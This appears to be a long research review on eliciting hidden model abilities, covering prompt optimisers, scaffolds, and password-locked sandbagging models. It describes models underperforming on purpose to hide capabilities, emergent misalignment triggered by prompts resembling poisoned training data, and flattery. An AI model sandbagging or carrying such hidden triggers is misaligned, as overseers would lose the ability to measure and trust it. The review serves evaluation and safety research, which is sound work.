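Automatic optimisers try many more prompts than most people would, but one may fix a failure that another doesn't. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 559 chess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move matched the reference solution. All the models started with a one-line instruction to find the best move. Six optimisers then tried to improve this prompt using a separate set of 559 puzzles. Each optimiser ran three times per model.

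DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 14.5% of the test puzzles with the original prompt. Five of the six optimisers left its score between 14.5% and 15.0%, with no statistically significant gain. The sixth, GEPA, which revises the prompt using written feedback on failed attempts, raised it to 16.3%, a significant gain. GEPA raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's score only from 26.3% to 27.0%, while four other optimisers raised it to between 32% and 34%. A tester who used only one optimiser could therefore have concluded that prompts affect only DeepSeek (with GEPA) or only Flash Lite (with SIMBA, one of the others).

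Lesort and colleagues also gave each model the prompts that the optimisers had produced for other models. DeepSeek's best result, 17.6%, came from a prompt produced for Jev 1.13, a model that picks from a list of legal moves and solved only 7.3% of the puzzles at first. The six optimisers run on DeepSeek directly had not produced a prompt as good. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no significant gain from any optimiser, but some borrowed prompts did help it by the study's criterion. That criterion was lenient for Haiku because the model gave identical answers in every repetition, so Lesort and colleagues counted any difference as significant.

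Chance accounts for some of these results. The optimisers produced a new prompt in 43 of the combinations, and at the usual 5% level about two of these would look like improvements even if none were. The study found 14. The gains were also small, which is a more serious reservation about the variance test. The largest was 7.6 percentage points, and DeepSeek never reached 18%. If doing the task means solving half the puzzles, none of the six optimisers closed the failure for any of the eight models, even though their results differed on whether prompts matter.

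Prompts can also change which model appears to have the limit. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), Aali, Mohsin and colleagues tested six models on seven benchmarks with five kinds of prompt, two of which came from optimisers. The best prompts raised accuracy by about six points on average over the standard prompt and changed the ranking of the models on five of the benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, which requires calculations from patients' notes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 21.0% with the standard prompt and o3-mini scored 34.0%. With each model's best prompt, Claude scored 35.3% and o3-mini 34.7%. Claude improved when prompted to reason in steps, which o3-mini does by default, so Claude's apparent weakness came mostly from answering too soon.

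In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) found larger changes in ranking among five unnamed models from 2024. They compared the rankings before and after optimisation using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. Tau averaged 0.23 over eight datasets when the optimiser rewrote only the instructions, and 0.36 over three datasets when it also chose worked examples. With five models, a tau of 0.2 means six of the ten pairs keep their order and four swap. Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat the optimisation, so some swaps between closely matched models may be due to chance. Still, doing worse than other models on a shared prompt is weak evidence of a limit.

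### Obstacles that every prompt shares

Rewording the prompt doesn't change the scaffold, so if the scaffold is causing the failure, every prompt in the push set may fail for the same reason. A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal themselves. Its score reflects how many actions a model needs compared with people.

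In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with a standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a scaffold that preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. These are the best scores across several settings for how much the model reasons. At the highest setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. Across all settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard scaffold, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the other. More reasoning could evidently make up for only part of the lost memory.

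OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold deleted the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out its plan again each time. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later found a gap in the same direction when it tested Astra.

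ARC Prize considers the lower score valid because the standard scaffold gives every company's model the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games while keeping its own notes. The 62.7% score is the relevant figure for judging whether Astra can manage its memory that way, but it is far too low as a measure of whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games at all.

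Programming tasks show equally large differences. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with one scaffold and 34% with another on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. That comparison doesn't show which part of the scaffold caused the difference. Sometimes the cause is trivial. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a scaffold that scored 19.1% when researchers connected it to the benchmark with minimal software and 73.4% when they connected it fully.

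However, many scaffold changes have no more effect than a second try. In its own experiments on a set of hard tasks, *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning one scaffold. The tasks that only one scaffold solved also differed between runs. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 26.7 points, but the noise in a single trial was 13.3 points. A tester who tries several scaffolds therefore needs repeated runs as much as one who tries several prompts. A new scaffold is most informative when the tester can name the obstacle it removes, as with the deleted reasoning in ARC-AGI-3.

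### Failures that have stayed put

A limit is easiest to accept when there is a reason to expect it. Suppose someone generates a random four-digit code after a model's training has ended. Unless the prompt contains the code or clues to it, the model can do no better on average than one correct guess in 10,000. Rewording the prompt cannot change this, and a tester does not need to try twenty prompts to establish it. Letting the model look up the code closes the failure, so the limit applies only to methods that give the model no new information.

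Missing knowledge may also explain some flat results in practice. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) tested four families of optimisers on strong reasoning models and found no gain on five external benchmarks. In three of five unconstrained runs, the search made performance collapse. For tasks that depend on knowledge the model lacks, the paper recommends retrieval or a larger model instead of more prompt search. Missing knowledge need not explain every flat result here, since these models already reason at length by default.

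Aali and colleagues found a similar plateau. Averaged over models and benchmarks, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the two optimisers then reached only 66.3%. Scores on Medec, a benchmark about finding errors in clinical notes, changed little with any prompt, which they attribute to probable gaps in knowledge. That explanation fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored between 58% and 63% with all five prompts, better than it fits Llama 3.3 70B, whose score rose from 52.9% to 62.0%. Changing the prompt evidently closed some of Llama's failures, even if others came from missing knowledge.

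Other failures have persisted even though the model had the information it needed. In one FoamBench case, a flow around two square obstacles, the prompt gives the obstacles' size and location. Even with retrieval and the reviewing step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the wrong geometry. Somasekharan and colleagues attribute this to poor spatial reasoning. This is one case with a model from 2024, so it is worth retesting on newer models but is weak evidence about them. The evidence for a limit is much stronger for the Tower of Hanoi, where the 2025 models failed to write out hundreds of correct moves under a wide range of prompts and tools.

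In the chess study, Lesort and colleagues examined three of the models that had improved and found that most of the gains were on puzzles rated below 2,200. The models still failed most of the hardest puzzles, partly because these take three to five moves and every move has to be right. If a model has a 60% chance of finding each move, independently, it solves about 8% of five-move puzzles. At 70% per move, it still solves only about 17%. The optimised prompts did improve accuracy on most single moves in the long puzzles, so the overall score understates the models' progress.

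Further training has also reached a limit in chess. Lesort and colleagues cite a study by Hwang and colleagues in which models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, stopped improving when they solved 25% to 30% of puzzles. Hwang and colleagues suspected that the original models could not keep track of the board well enough for training to build on. A plateau in training is stronger evidence than another set of prompts that bring no improvement, because training can change the model's weights as well as how it uses them. But this limit doesn't apply to language models in general. In the new study, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55% of the puzzles with the one-line prompt, although the two studies used different puzzles.

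The amount of reasoning may account for part of the difference. With the original prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash produced about 940 tokens per move and DeepSeek V4 Pro only about 13, hardly more than the move itself. A larger token budget, which the optimisers did not control, might therefore close DeepSeek's failures. GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 are better candidates for failures that cannot be closed. They produced about 1,500 and 8,200 tokens per move and solved just under a third of the puzzles, and none of the six optimisers improved their results significantly. However, Lesort and colleagues tested both models only on a low reasoning setting.

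## How often do prompts miss an ability known to be present?

If twenty prompts fail to get a model to solve a chess puzzle, nobody knows whether the model has an ability that the prompts missed. To count how often prompts miss an ability, researchers train a model to hide one and keep a way to show that the model still has it. Every attempt that fails to bring out the ability then counts as a miss.

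### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained a model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to answer like a much weaker model when it didn't. The password contains nothing about the problem, so the score with the password shows what the model can do without help.

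Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability only if some prompt brings out the ability without supplying it. For example, a prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator could show that it can translate French words, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary could not.

Researchers also have to check that the planting worked. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), each model had learned to keep one word secret. The researchers asked it for an obvious hint that did not contain the word, collected 1,000 replies, and had GPT-4 rate how closely each reply pointed to the word. For comparison, they put the word in the original model's prompt and asked it for the same kind of hint.

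After locking their models, which had about 7 billion parameters, Greenblatt and colleagues tried to restore the hidden performance without the password by fine-tuning, a short period of further training on examples of the task. The tasks were programming, competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU. On the tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer is less informative and easier to memorise.

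Poor demonstrations restored less of the ability, however many were used. Training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked model's scores above Llama 7B's but often left them far below its own scores with the password. When training used only a reward for each correct answer, without demonstrations, success depended on how often the locked model was already right. This training did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it seldom produced a correct solution to reward.

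None of this shows how often prompts miss an ability known to be present. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their models poorly suited to testing prompts because they took no special care to make the lock resist prompting.

### Prompts and fine-tuning on the same models

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) directly compared ways of bringing out a model's hidden abilities. Some of the models had a password lock, and others also had "circuit breaking", which trains the model's internal states to differ when the password is missing and is meant to make the lock harder to undo. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal states, could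 not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked, so a push set made up of prompts would have missed the ability.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tested four models of this kind, all versions of Mistral, and four ordinary models whose prompt told them to underperform. They tried two methods that leave the weights unchanged. One put five solved examples in the prompt, and the other began the model's reply with a phrase committing it to the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, with MMLU scores in the last four rows. The last column gives accuracy after the better of two kinds of fine-tuning.

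| Model | How the ability was hidden | Reply begun for the model | Five examples | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | Password | 57% | 58% | 39% |
| Mistral, instruct | Password | 50% | 51% | 21% |
| Mistral, base | Password and circuit breaking | 61% | 27% | 58% |
| Mistral, instruct | Password and circuit breaking | 25% | 28% | 34% |
| Mistral 24B | Instruction | 31% | 16% | 68% |
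| Qwen3 32B | Instruction | 68% | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Instruction | 42% | 51% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Instruction | 28% | 20% | 74% |

Random guessing scores about 25%. Without any push, the last four models scored 24%, 27%, 47% and 17%. So at least one of the two pushes worked well on four of the eight models (the first three and Qwen). The other four models' scores moved by 15 points or less, and a tester who read the 20% threshold in the practitioner's guide as 20 percentage points would have concluded that their failures could not be closed.

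That is a miss rate of 50%, which matches the middle detection rate assumed in the earlier Bayes calculation. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 84%. Even that interval assumes the models are independent, and five of them are Mistrals. The push set was also small, with only two pushes. In the last four rows, the instruction to underperform stayed in the prompt, so those rows measure whether a push can override an instruction. Most natural failures involve no such instruction.

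The third row supports trying different kinds of prompts. With five examples, the model scored close to chance, but supplying the first few words of its reply raised its score to 61%. Trying twenty different sets of examples might still have missed the ability.

Fine-tuning missed abilities too. It did worse than either prompt on both models with only a password, possibly because there was too little training data. Niyigaba and colleagues used four demonstrations for the models in the last four rows. If they also used four for the others, that is far fewer than the hundreds needed for MMLU in 2024. The results also varied between repetitions. For Qwen, one kind of fine-tuning averaged 64% on MMLU with a standard deviation of 19 points.

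Combining methods helped some models more than others. Niyigaba and colleagues switched off attention heads whose activity became less coordinated with related heads when the model underperformed. Combining this with five examples raised Llama's score from 20% to 47%, but Mistral 24B's only from 16% to 19%.

Some of the failures showed signs of knowledge even without a push. On ARC-Challenge, Mistral 24B scored 16.5% when told to underperform, and 6.4% when five examples were added. Random guessing among the four options would score about 25%. If the model was choosing among those options, it could hardly have missed the right answer so often without knowing which one it was. A score well below chance is a sign of knowledge, though in a natural failure a widespread misconception could also cause one.

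Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found prompting unreliable when they tried worked examples and 16 other prompts on models with planted hidden abilities and on ordinary models without them. Different ordinary models responded to different prompts, and some prompts with no apparent bearing on the task raised their scores as much as prompts raised the scores of models with hidden abilities. The researchers also struggled to run each of the many combinations often enough. By contrast, training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored full performance in both models with hidden abilities, though it also raised some ordinary models' scores by about 10 points.

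### When does fine-tuning reveal an ability, and when does it teach one?

Those 10 points could mean that one demonstration taught the ordinary models something, or that they too had been performing below their ability. The gain could also be partly luck, since Taylor and colleagues kept whichever stage of training scored highest. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training, so the starting score cannot show which explanation is right.

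The type of training also doesn't show whether the ability was already present. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced, while training by reward may just make existing behaviour more likely.

In one test by Taylor and colleagues, most models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses after a single demonstration. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by copying the demonstrated moves, which is a very narrow kind of teaching. In another case, a demonstration raised the score of a model with a planted ability by about 35 points, while the password that unlocked the ability raised it by only 13. The other 22 points cannot have come from the planted ability alone, so a tester who didn't know about the password would have greatly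 overestimated the model's hidden ability.

**How many examples it takes.** Revealing an ability should take less information than teaching one, and Donoway and colleagues propose a way to measure this. Before the model trains on example i, let ℓᵢ be minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. This is the number of bits of surprise. Let L be the average surprise on fresh examples once training is over. The excess description length of training on n examples is then

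EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L).

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.2 bits after 100 examples. The first stays at 2 bits for five examples and then drops immediately to 0.2, so its EDL is 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. The second improves evenly over all 100 examples, so its loss averages 0.9 bits above the final value and its EDL is about 90 bits. We would expect the first pattern if training revealed an ability and the second if it taught one, even though the two models' scores match before and after training.

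*Bits That Count* reports that when training elicits an ability instead of teaching it, a few bits from a single example are often enough to reach a large part of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap. So few parameters have little room to store a new skill, so the model probably already had most of what it needed.

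The number of examples a model needs does not prove whether they taught it an ability or revealed one it already had. Even a single example can teach a simple convention, such as swapped labels. Donoway and colleagues also show that learning the answer format produces an early improvement by itself, which a tester could mistake for evidence of an existing ability. On MMLU, models that certainly had the knowledge still needed hundreds of examples.

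The difference in learning speed is also not always large. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed a model as it learned the identifiers of medical terms. Early on, the model learned terms for which it already showed some hidden knowledge at a rate of 21.1% per pass through the data, compared with 9.7% for the rest. Learning stopped by the tenth pass for the first group and continued to the twentieth for the second. A twofold difference is too small to classify a single failure by its learning speed.

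If training on some problems restores performance on quite different ones, the training probably removed an obstacle common to both. Greenblatt and colleagues found complete transfer between areas of mathematics and good transfer between mathematics and programming, while transfer on MMLU varied by subject. Transfer often occurred even when each area had its own password, but fine-tuning on an area that had never been locked did little to unlock the others.

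Taylor and colleagues had mixed results with two models that had hidden abilities. In one, a demonstration from a set of science questions raised scores on two other tasks by 17 and 41 points. In the other, training on one task had almost no effect on the rest. An ordinary model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems whether the demonstration came from programming or from the reasoning problems themselves. A gain that extends to other tasks therefore suggests a shared obstacle but does not show that anyone planted it, and a gain limited to one task is consistent with either explanation.

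Facts make a cleaner test, because learning the capital of one country does not teach a model the capital of another. Research on "unlearning", which tries to delete knowledge from a trained model, uses this. After applying common unlearning methods, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) recovered at least 88% of the earlier accuracy on knowledge from the original training, provided that the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities. Most of the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that even training on unrelated material could bring back erased knowledge, and that the weights moved in almost exactly the opposite direction to the original erasure.

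The best comparison is a control model that gets the same training but never had the ability. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the ideal case in unlearning, where a model retrained from scratch without the content should not regain it from harmless further training, though an "unlearned" model tends to. Suppose one demonstration takes the model under test from 30% to 70% and the control from 30% to 40%. Learning from the demonstration then accounts for about 10 points of the tested model's 40-point gain, and the other 30 need another explanation.

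Nobody can retrain a frontier model to leave out one ability, so in practice the control will be a smaller or older model that differs in other ways. An easier control is to fine-tune the same model on bad demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on the weak model's own answers, scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The locked models could learn little from those answers, so the training probably raised scores just by disturbing the lock.

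### Evidence that doesn't depend on a working prompt

Older work looked for hidden abilities in ordinary models, where nobody had planted them. Hu and Levy (2023), for example, compared models' probabilities with their prompted answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024), Wang and Zhou changed only how the software picks tokens. They followed the next most probable first tokens as well as the most probable one, and some of these paths contained step-by-step reasoning that nobody had asked for. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), by Park and colleagues, studied small image-generating models during training. Changing the models' internal states could make them combine features correctly before ordinary prompts could. These results showed that hidden abilities exist, but not how common they are in large language models.

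*Inside-Out* (2025) reports questions that a model never answered correctly in 1,000 attempts, even though it ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate in a test of its internal knowledge. With no successes in 1,000 independent attempts, the true success rate is probably below 0.3%, so more sampling would be a poor way to close such a failure. Giving the model a list of candidate answers might work, but someone would have to include the correct one, and recognising an answer is a different task from producing it.

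*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a simpler obstacle, in which a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered YES to every question and so had an accuracy of exactly 50%. But the margin by which it preferred YES was larger when YES was correct. If the margin were typically 5.2 for true statements and 4.4 for false ones, the model would say YES to both because both are above zero, but a cut-off at 4.8 would separate them. The knowledge is lost at the last step, and correcting the cut-off recovers it. A prompt that left both margins above zero would look useless even if it widened the gap between them.

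Le and colleagues found a similar threshold in locked models. They compared a model's internal states with and without the password and calculated the direction v in which they differed. They then replaced the state h with

h − (h·v)v + t·v,

which removes the state's position along v and sets it to t, the position it has when the model answers properly. In eleven locked models this recovered between 94% and 101% of the lost accuracy, about as much as fine-tuning did. On the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 94% and 99% for two Mistral models but only 44% for a Gemma model.

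Accuracy rose unevenly as t changed. In one model it stayed low until t had moved about 60% of the way from the locked position to the unlocked one, then climbed steeply. If prompts act on a switch like this, a prompt could move it halfway without changing the score, and a tester who tried several such prompts would see a flat result. The experiment doesn't show that prompts do act this way.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read an answer from a model's internal states. It may learn part of the task itself, which is another version of the teaching problem. A control helps here too, such as a probe trained the same way on a model that lacks the knowledge. The replacement method avoids the problem because it inserts the same value for every question, but it needs examples of the model answering properly, which a tester doesn't have for a natural failure that no prompt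 has closed.

### Do natural failures behave like planted ones?

Tests on planted abilities may overstate how often prompts miss natural ones. A password lock trains the model to perform badly on every prompt without the password, so the model learns to resist other prompts. By contrast, nobody trained GPT-3 to ignore a request for step-by-step reasoning. A push set that misses half of the planted abilities might miss far fewer natural ones.

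The bias probably runs the other way for fine-tuning, which may recover locked abilities more easily than naturally hidden ones. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained most of their models to be especially good at the task, which may have made the hidden skill easier to recover. A password lock is also a simple rule, whereas a natural failure may depend on the context in complicated ways. Their training by reward also had something to build on, because even the locked answers were poor imitations of good solutions. Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that models with a password lock may be easier to unlock than models that decide for themselves to underperform.

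Two experiments test how much the method of planting matters. Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply chains of simple functions to numbers. Models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that got it afterwards, though still few. Le and colleagues used rewards to train a model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation, without any password. Their replacement method recovered about 99% of the model's lost accuracy.

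However, the direction that unlocked a password-locked model was almost unrelated to the one that unlocked a model following an instruction to underperform, and neither direction worked on the other model. If two deliberate ways of hiding an ability differ this much, a natural failure may well differ from both. The results of a validation study that used only planted abilities might therefore not apply to natural failures.

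Natural cases cannot simply replace them. Greenblatt and colleagues know of only a few, such as models that gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Most known cases were discovered because somebody found a prompt that worked, so a collection of them would leave out the abilities that prompts miss.

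## Does the test work for habits such as flattery or repetitive writing?

For a habit, the test can show that a model can behave differently, but not that it will do so without being asked. If a prompt reliably gets a model to solve a puzzle, anyone who needs the solution can use that prompt. But a habit is what the model does when the prompt leaves the choice open. Most models will criticise a weak essay when told to be harsh, yet a student who only asks "what do you think?" may still get praise.

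A right answer is always welcome, but a behaviour such as criticism is only appropriate in some cases. A model that criticises every essay is no more useful than one that praises every essay, so a tester has to measure the behaviour both where it is appropriate and where it isn't.

Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, tried to measure the gap between what models can write and what they do write. GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro produced 300 responses, half of them stories and half practical advice. None solved the problem through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything else without a cause. When asked for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 80% to 87% of trials. This is weak evidence of a gap, because a miracle would be out of place in practical advice, and listing miracles is a different task from ending a story with one. Shigemura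 was also the only person to label the responses, and counted doubtful cases as ordinary solutions.

### Asking for missing information

Models seldom ask a question when a request leaves out something important. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured this by taking real requests to a commercial assistant and removing information from them in two stages. One request asked for a five-point summary of an article's economic implications. The first stage removed the words that asked for a summary, and the second left only "Help me work on this article". A simulated user had the full request and revealed a missing detail only if the model asked about it.

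Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a question on fewer than 11% of the vague requests. Zhang, Bao and colleagues then tried to make one open model, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more often. They compared a prompt that encouraged questions with two kinds of training. The first used the best dialogues from a large prepared set. The second, a form of reinforcement learning, favoured questions that recovered more information and led to better final answers. The table shows how often the model asked a question.

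| Qwen3.5-27B | Goal unclear | Goal and details missing | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompt encouraging questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Training on the best dialogues | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Under the variance test, a rise of about 40 points means that the failure was a default. Zhang, Bao and colleagues also conclude that the model already had the ability but did not use it. That is true of asking questions, but the prompt did little to help the model tell when a question was needed. The prompted model asked more often about complete requests than about those with an unclear goal. If half of all requests were complete and the other half lacked both goal and details, nearly half of its questions would be about complete requests. After reinforcement learning, the share would be about 5%.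 On requests with an unclear goal, the prompted model also recovered fewer missing items per question, 0.22 compared with 0.76 after reinforcement learning.

The comparison includes only one plain prompt, and a prompt that explained when to ask might have been more selective. It also doesn't show whether training revealed an ability or taught one, since the model trained on thousands of requests that had lost information in the same way. The new habit was weaker on other material. On AmbigQA, a set of questions, many with several valid readings, the trained model asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous ones, up from 1.1%.

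Some of the recorded failures may also be harmless. If a request still specifies five bullet points on an article's economic implications, most people would guess that the user wants a summary, and a clarifying question would only slow the user down.

### Repetitive writing

Sameness in creative writing is harder to see, because each text may look fine by itself. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for a model's tendency to concentrate on a few typical outputs when many others would be as good. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush".

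Yet even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with 12% in a much smaller collection of published poems. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that models have large vocabularies that they hardly use. But each model wrote about 70,000 poems, so a rhyme counts as part of its range even if it appeared in only one of them.

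The habits persisted across poems from 70,680 different prompts, which 19 models had written. A tester who saw so little change across rewordings might have inferred that the models couldn't avoid the habits, even though the prompts only had to set a form and a subject, and nobody designed them to draw out unusual words.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, designed a prompt for exactly this purpose. Instead of requesting one joke about coffee, the user requests five jokes and the probability of each. The idea rests on a theory of where the sameness comes from. People who rate answers for training may prefer familiar text, so that

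rating = true quality + α · log(probability of the text under the base model) + noise,

where the base model is the model before post-training, and a positive α means that raters favour typical text. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal scores for correctness, Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model they used. Among equally good answers, training on such ratings raises each base probability to a power γ greater than 1 and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the base model tells two equally good jokes 60% and 40% of the time and γ is 5, the trained model tells them 88% and 12% of the time.

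On this theory, the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a stock joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set. In creative writing, asking for a distribution made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Much of the variety had therefore survived post-training. This fits the bottle-uses study by Haase and colleagues, in which the prompt strongly affected originality.

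Asking for probabilities may add little. *Verbalized Sampling* found that its prompt beat a plain request for a list on creative tasks, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found it no better, and sometimes worse, than asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities after a plain request, 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities, and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. The corresponding results for Llama 8B were 92.4%, 93.8% and 89.3%. Most of the gain in variety may come from asking for many answers at once, at least on questions with a list of valid answers.

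Researchers also disagree about how much control prompts give over diversity. *PRISM* (2026) argues that existing methods rarely provide diversity on demand. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that they could adjust diversity in Gemini 2.5 Flash by asking for answers below a chosen probability, and that lower limits gave more variety.

None of this changes what happens when someone asks for one joke. An application could request five jokes and show one at random, which would change what users get without changing the model's weights. Otherwise, the fix may have to come from the training data, where typical ratings are not the only possible cause of repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

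### Flattery and honesty under rewording

Participants in a five-day training project in 2026 studied whether rewording prompts changes the results of alignment tests, which measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. They tested 14 models for honesty, attempts to persuade, and flattery. They started from seven base prompts, two each for honesty and persuasion and three for flattery, and made 26 variations, from typos and formatting to changes in tone and framing. They ran each base prompt 20 times and each variation four times.

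The results did not support the researchers' expectations that larger models would be steadier and that deeper changes would have larger effects. Most variations had inconsistent effects across tests and models. The exception was hypothetical framing, which consistently increased flattery. It affected weaker models more, though a few old Llama models accounted for much of that pattern.

Four runs are too few to detect most effects. If a model is dishonest half the time on some prompt, the rate measured over four runs has a standard error of 25 percentage points. With 26 variations and three tests there are 78 comparisons, and at the usual 5% level about four would look significant even if no variation had any effect. The effect of hypothetical framing is more credible than an isolated significant result, because earlier research had found that such framing can get past models' safeguards.

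The project had too few base prompts, and more runs would not have made up for that. Suppose the effect of hypothetical framing on flattery varies across base prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points. An average over three base prompts then estimates the general effect with a standard error of about 12 points, no matter how many runs each prompt gets. The project can therefore support claims about its seven prompts, but hardly any about flattery or honesty in ordinary conversations. Many scores were also close to 0 or 1, so a variation could hardly lower the low ones or raise the high ones. Since most of the variations were not meant to reduce flattery, their weak effects don't show that flattery is hard to reduce by prompting.

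### Bad habits that only some prompts bring out

A model can also behave well by default and badly under particular prompts. Betley and colleagues found an extreme form of this problem, which they named emergent misalignment, when models they had trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of preventing it. All three worked on the standard test questions, but the bad behaviour returned when the prompt resembled the training data.

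One experiment trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave bad answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt also told it to format its answer as Python code, the rate was 25%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no bad answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were bad.

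The third method, inoculation prompting, trains the model on examples with an added instruction that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, in the hope that the model will not behave that way without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that similar instructions, even some with the opposite meaning, could still trigger the behaviour.

Much smaller changes can also have large effects. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) added one or a few random tokens to the end of eight questions, with 200 variations and 30 answers to each. Another model rated the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100. In four models with narrow harmful training, the average spread in ratings across the variations was 51 to 74 points.

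Some of that spread may be chance. If it is the gap between the highest and lowest averages, and single answers vary with a standard deviation of 30 points, the averages for 200 equally harmful variations would still span about 30 points. But Li and colleagues could partly predict which variations led to the most harmful answers. They fitted a direction in the original model's internal states to the harmfulness of answers to other prompts, and it correlated with the effects of the added tokens at 0.53 to 0.75. These correlations are for groups of variations, and grouping reduces noise, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

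For questions that differed in meaning, a simpler measure worked. The closer a question was to the harmful training data in the original model's internal states, the more harmful the answers were after training (the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73). *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports a similar pattern for inoculation prompting, where this closeness predicted the strongest triggers better than text similarity did. A tester with the training data and access to a model's internal states could use such measures to choose prompts, which should work better than rewording standard questions at random.

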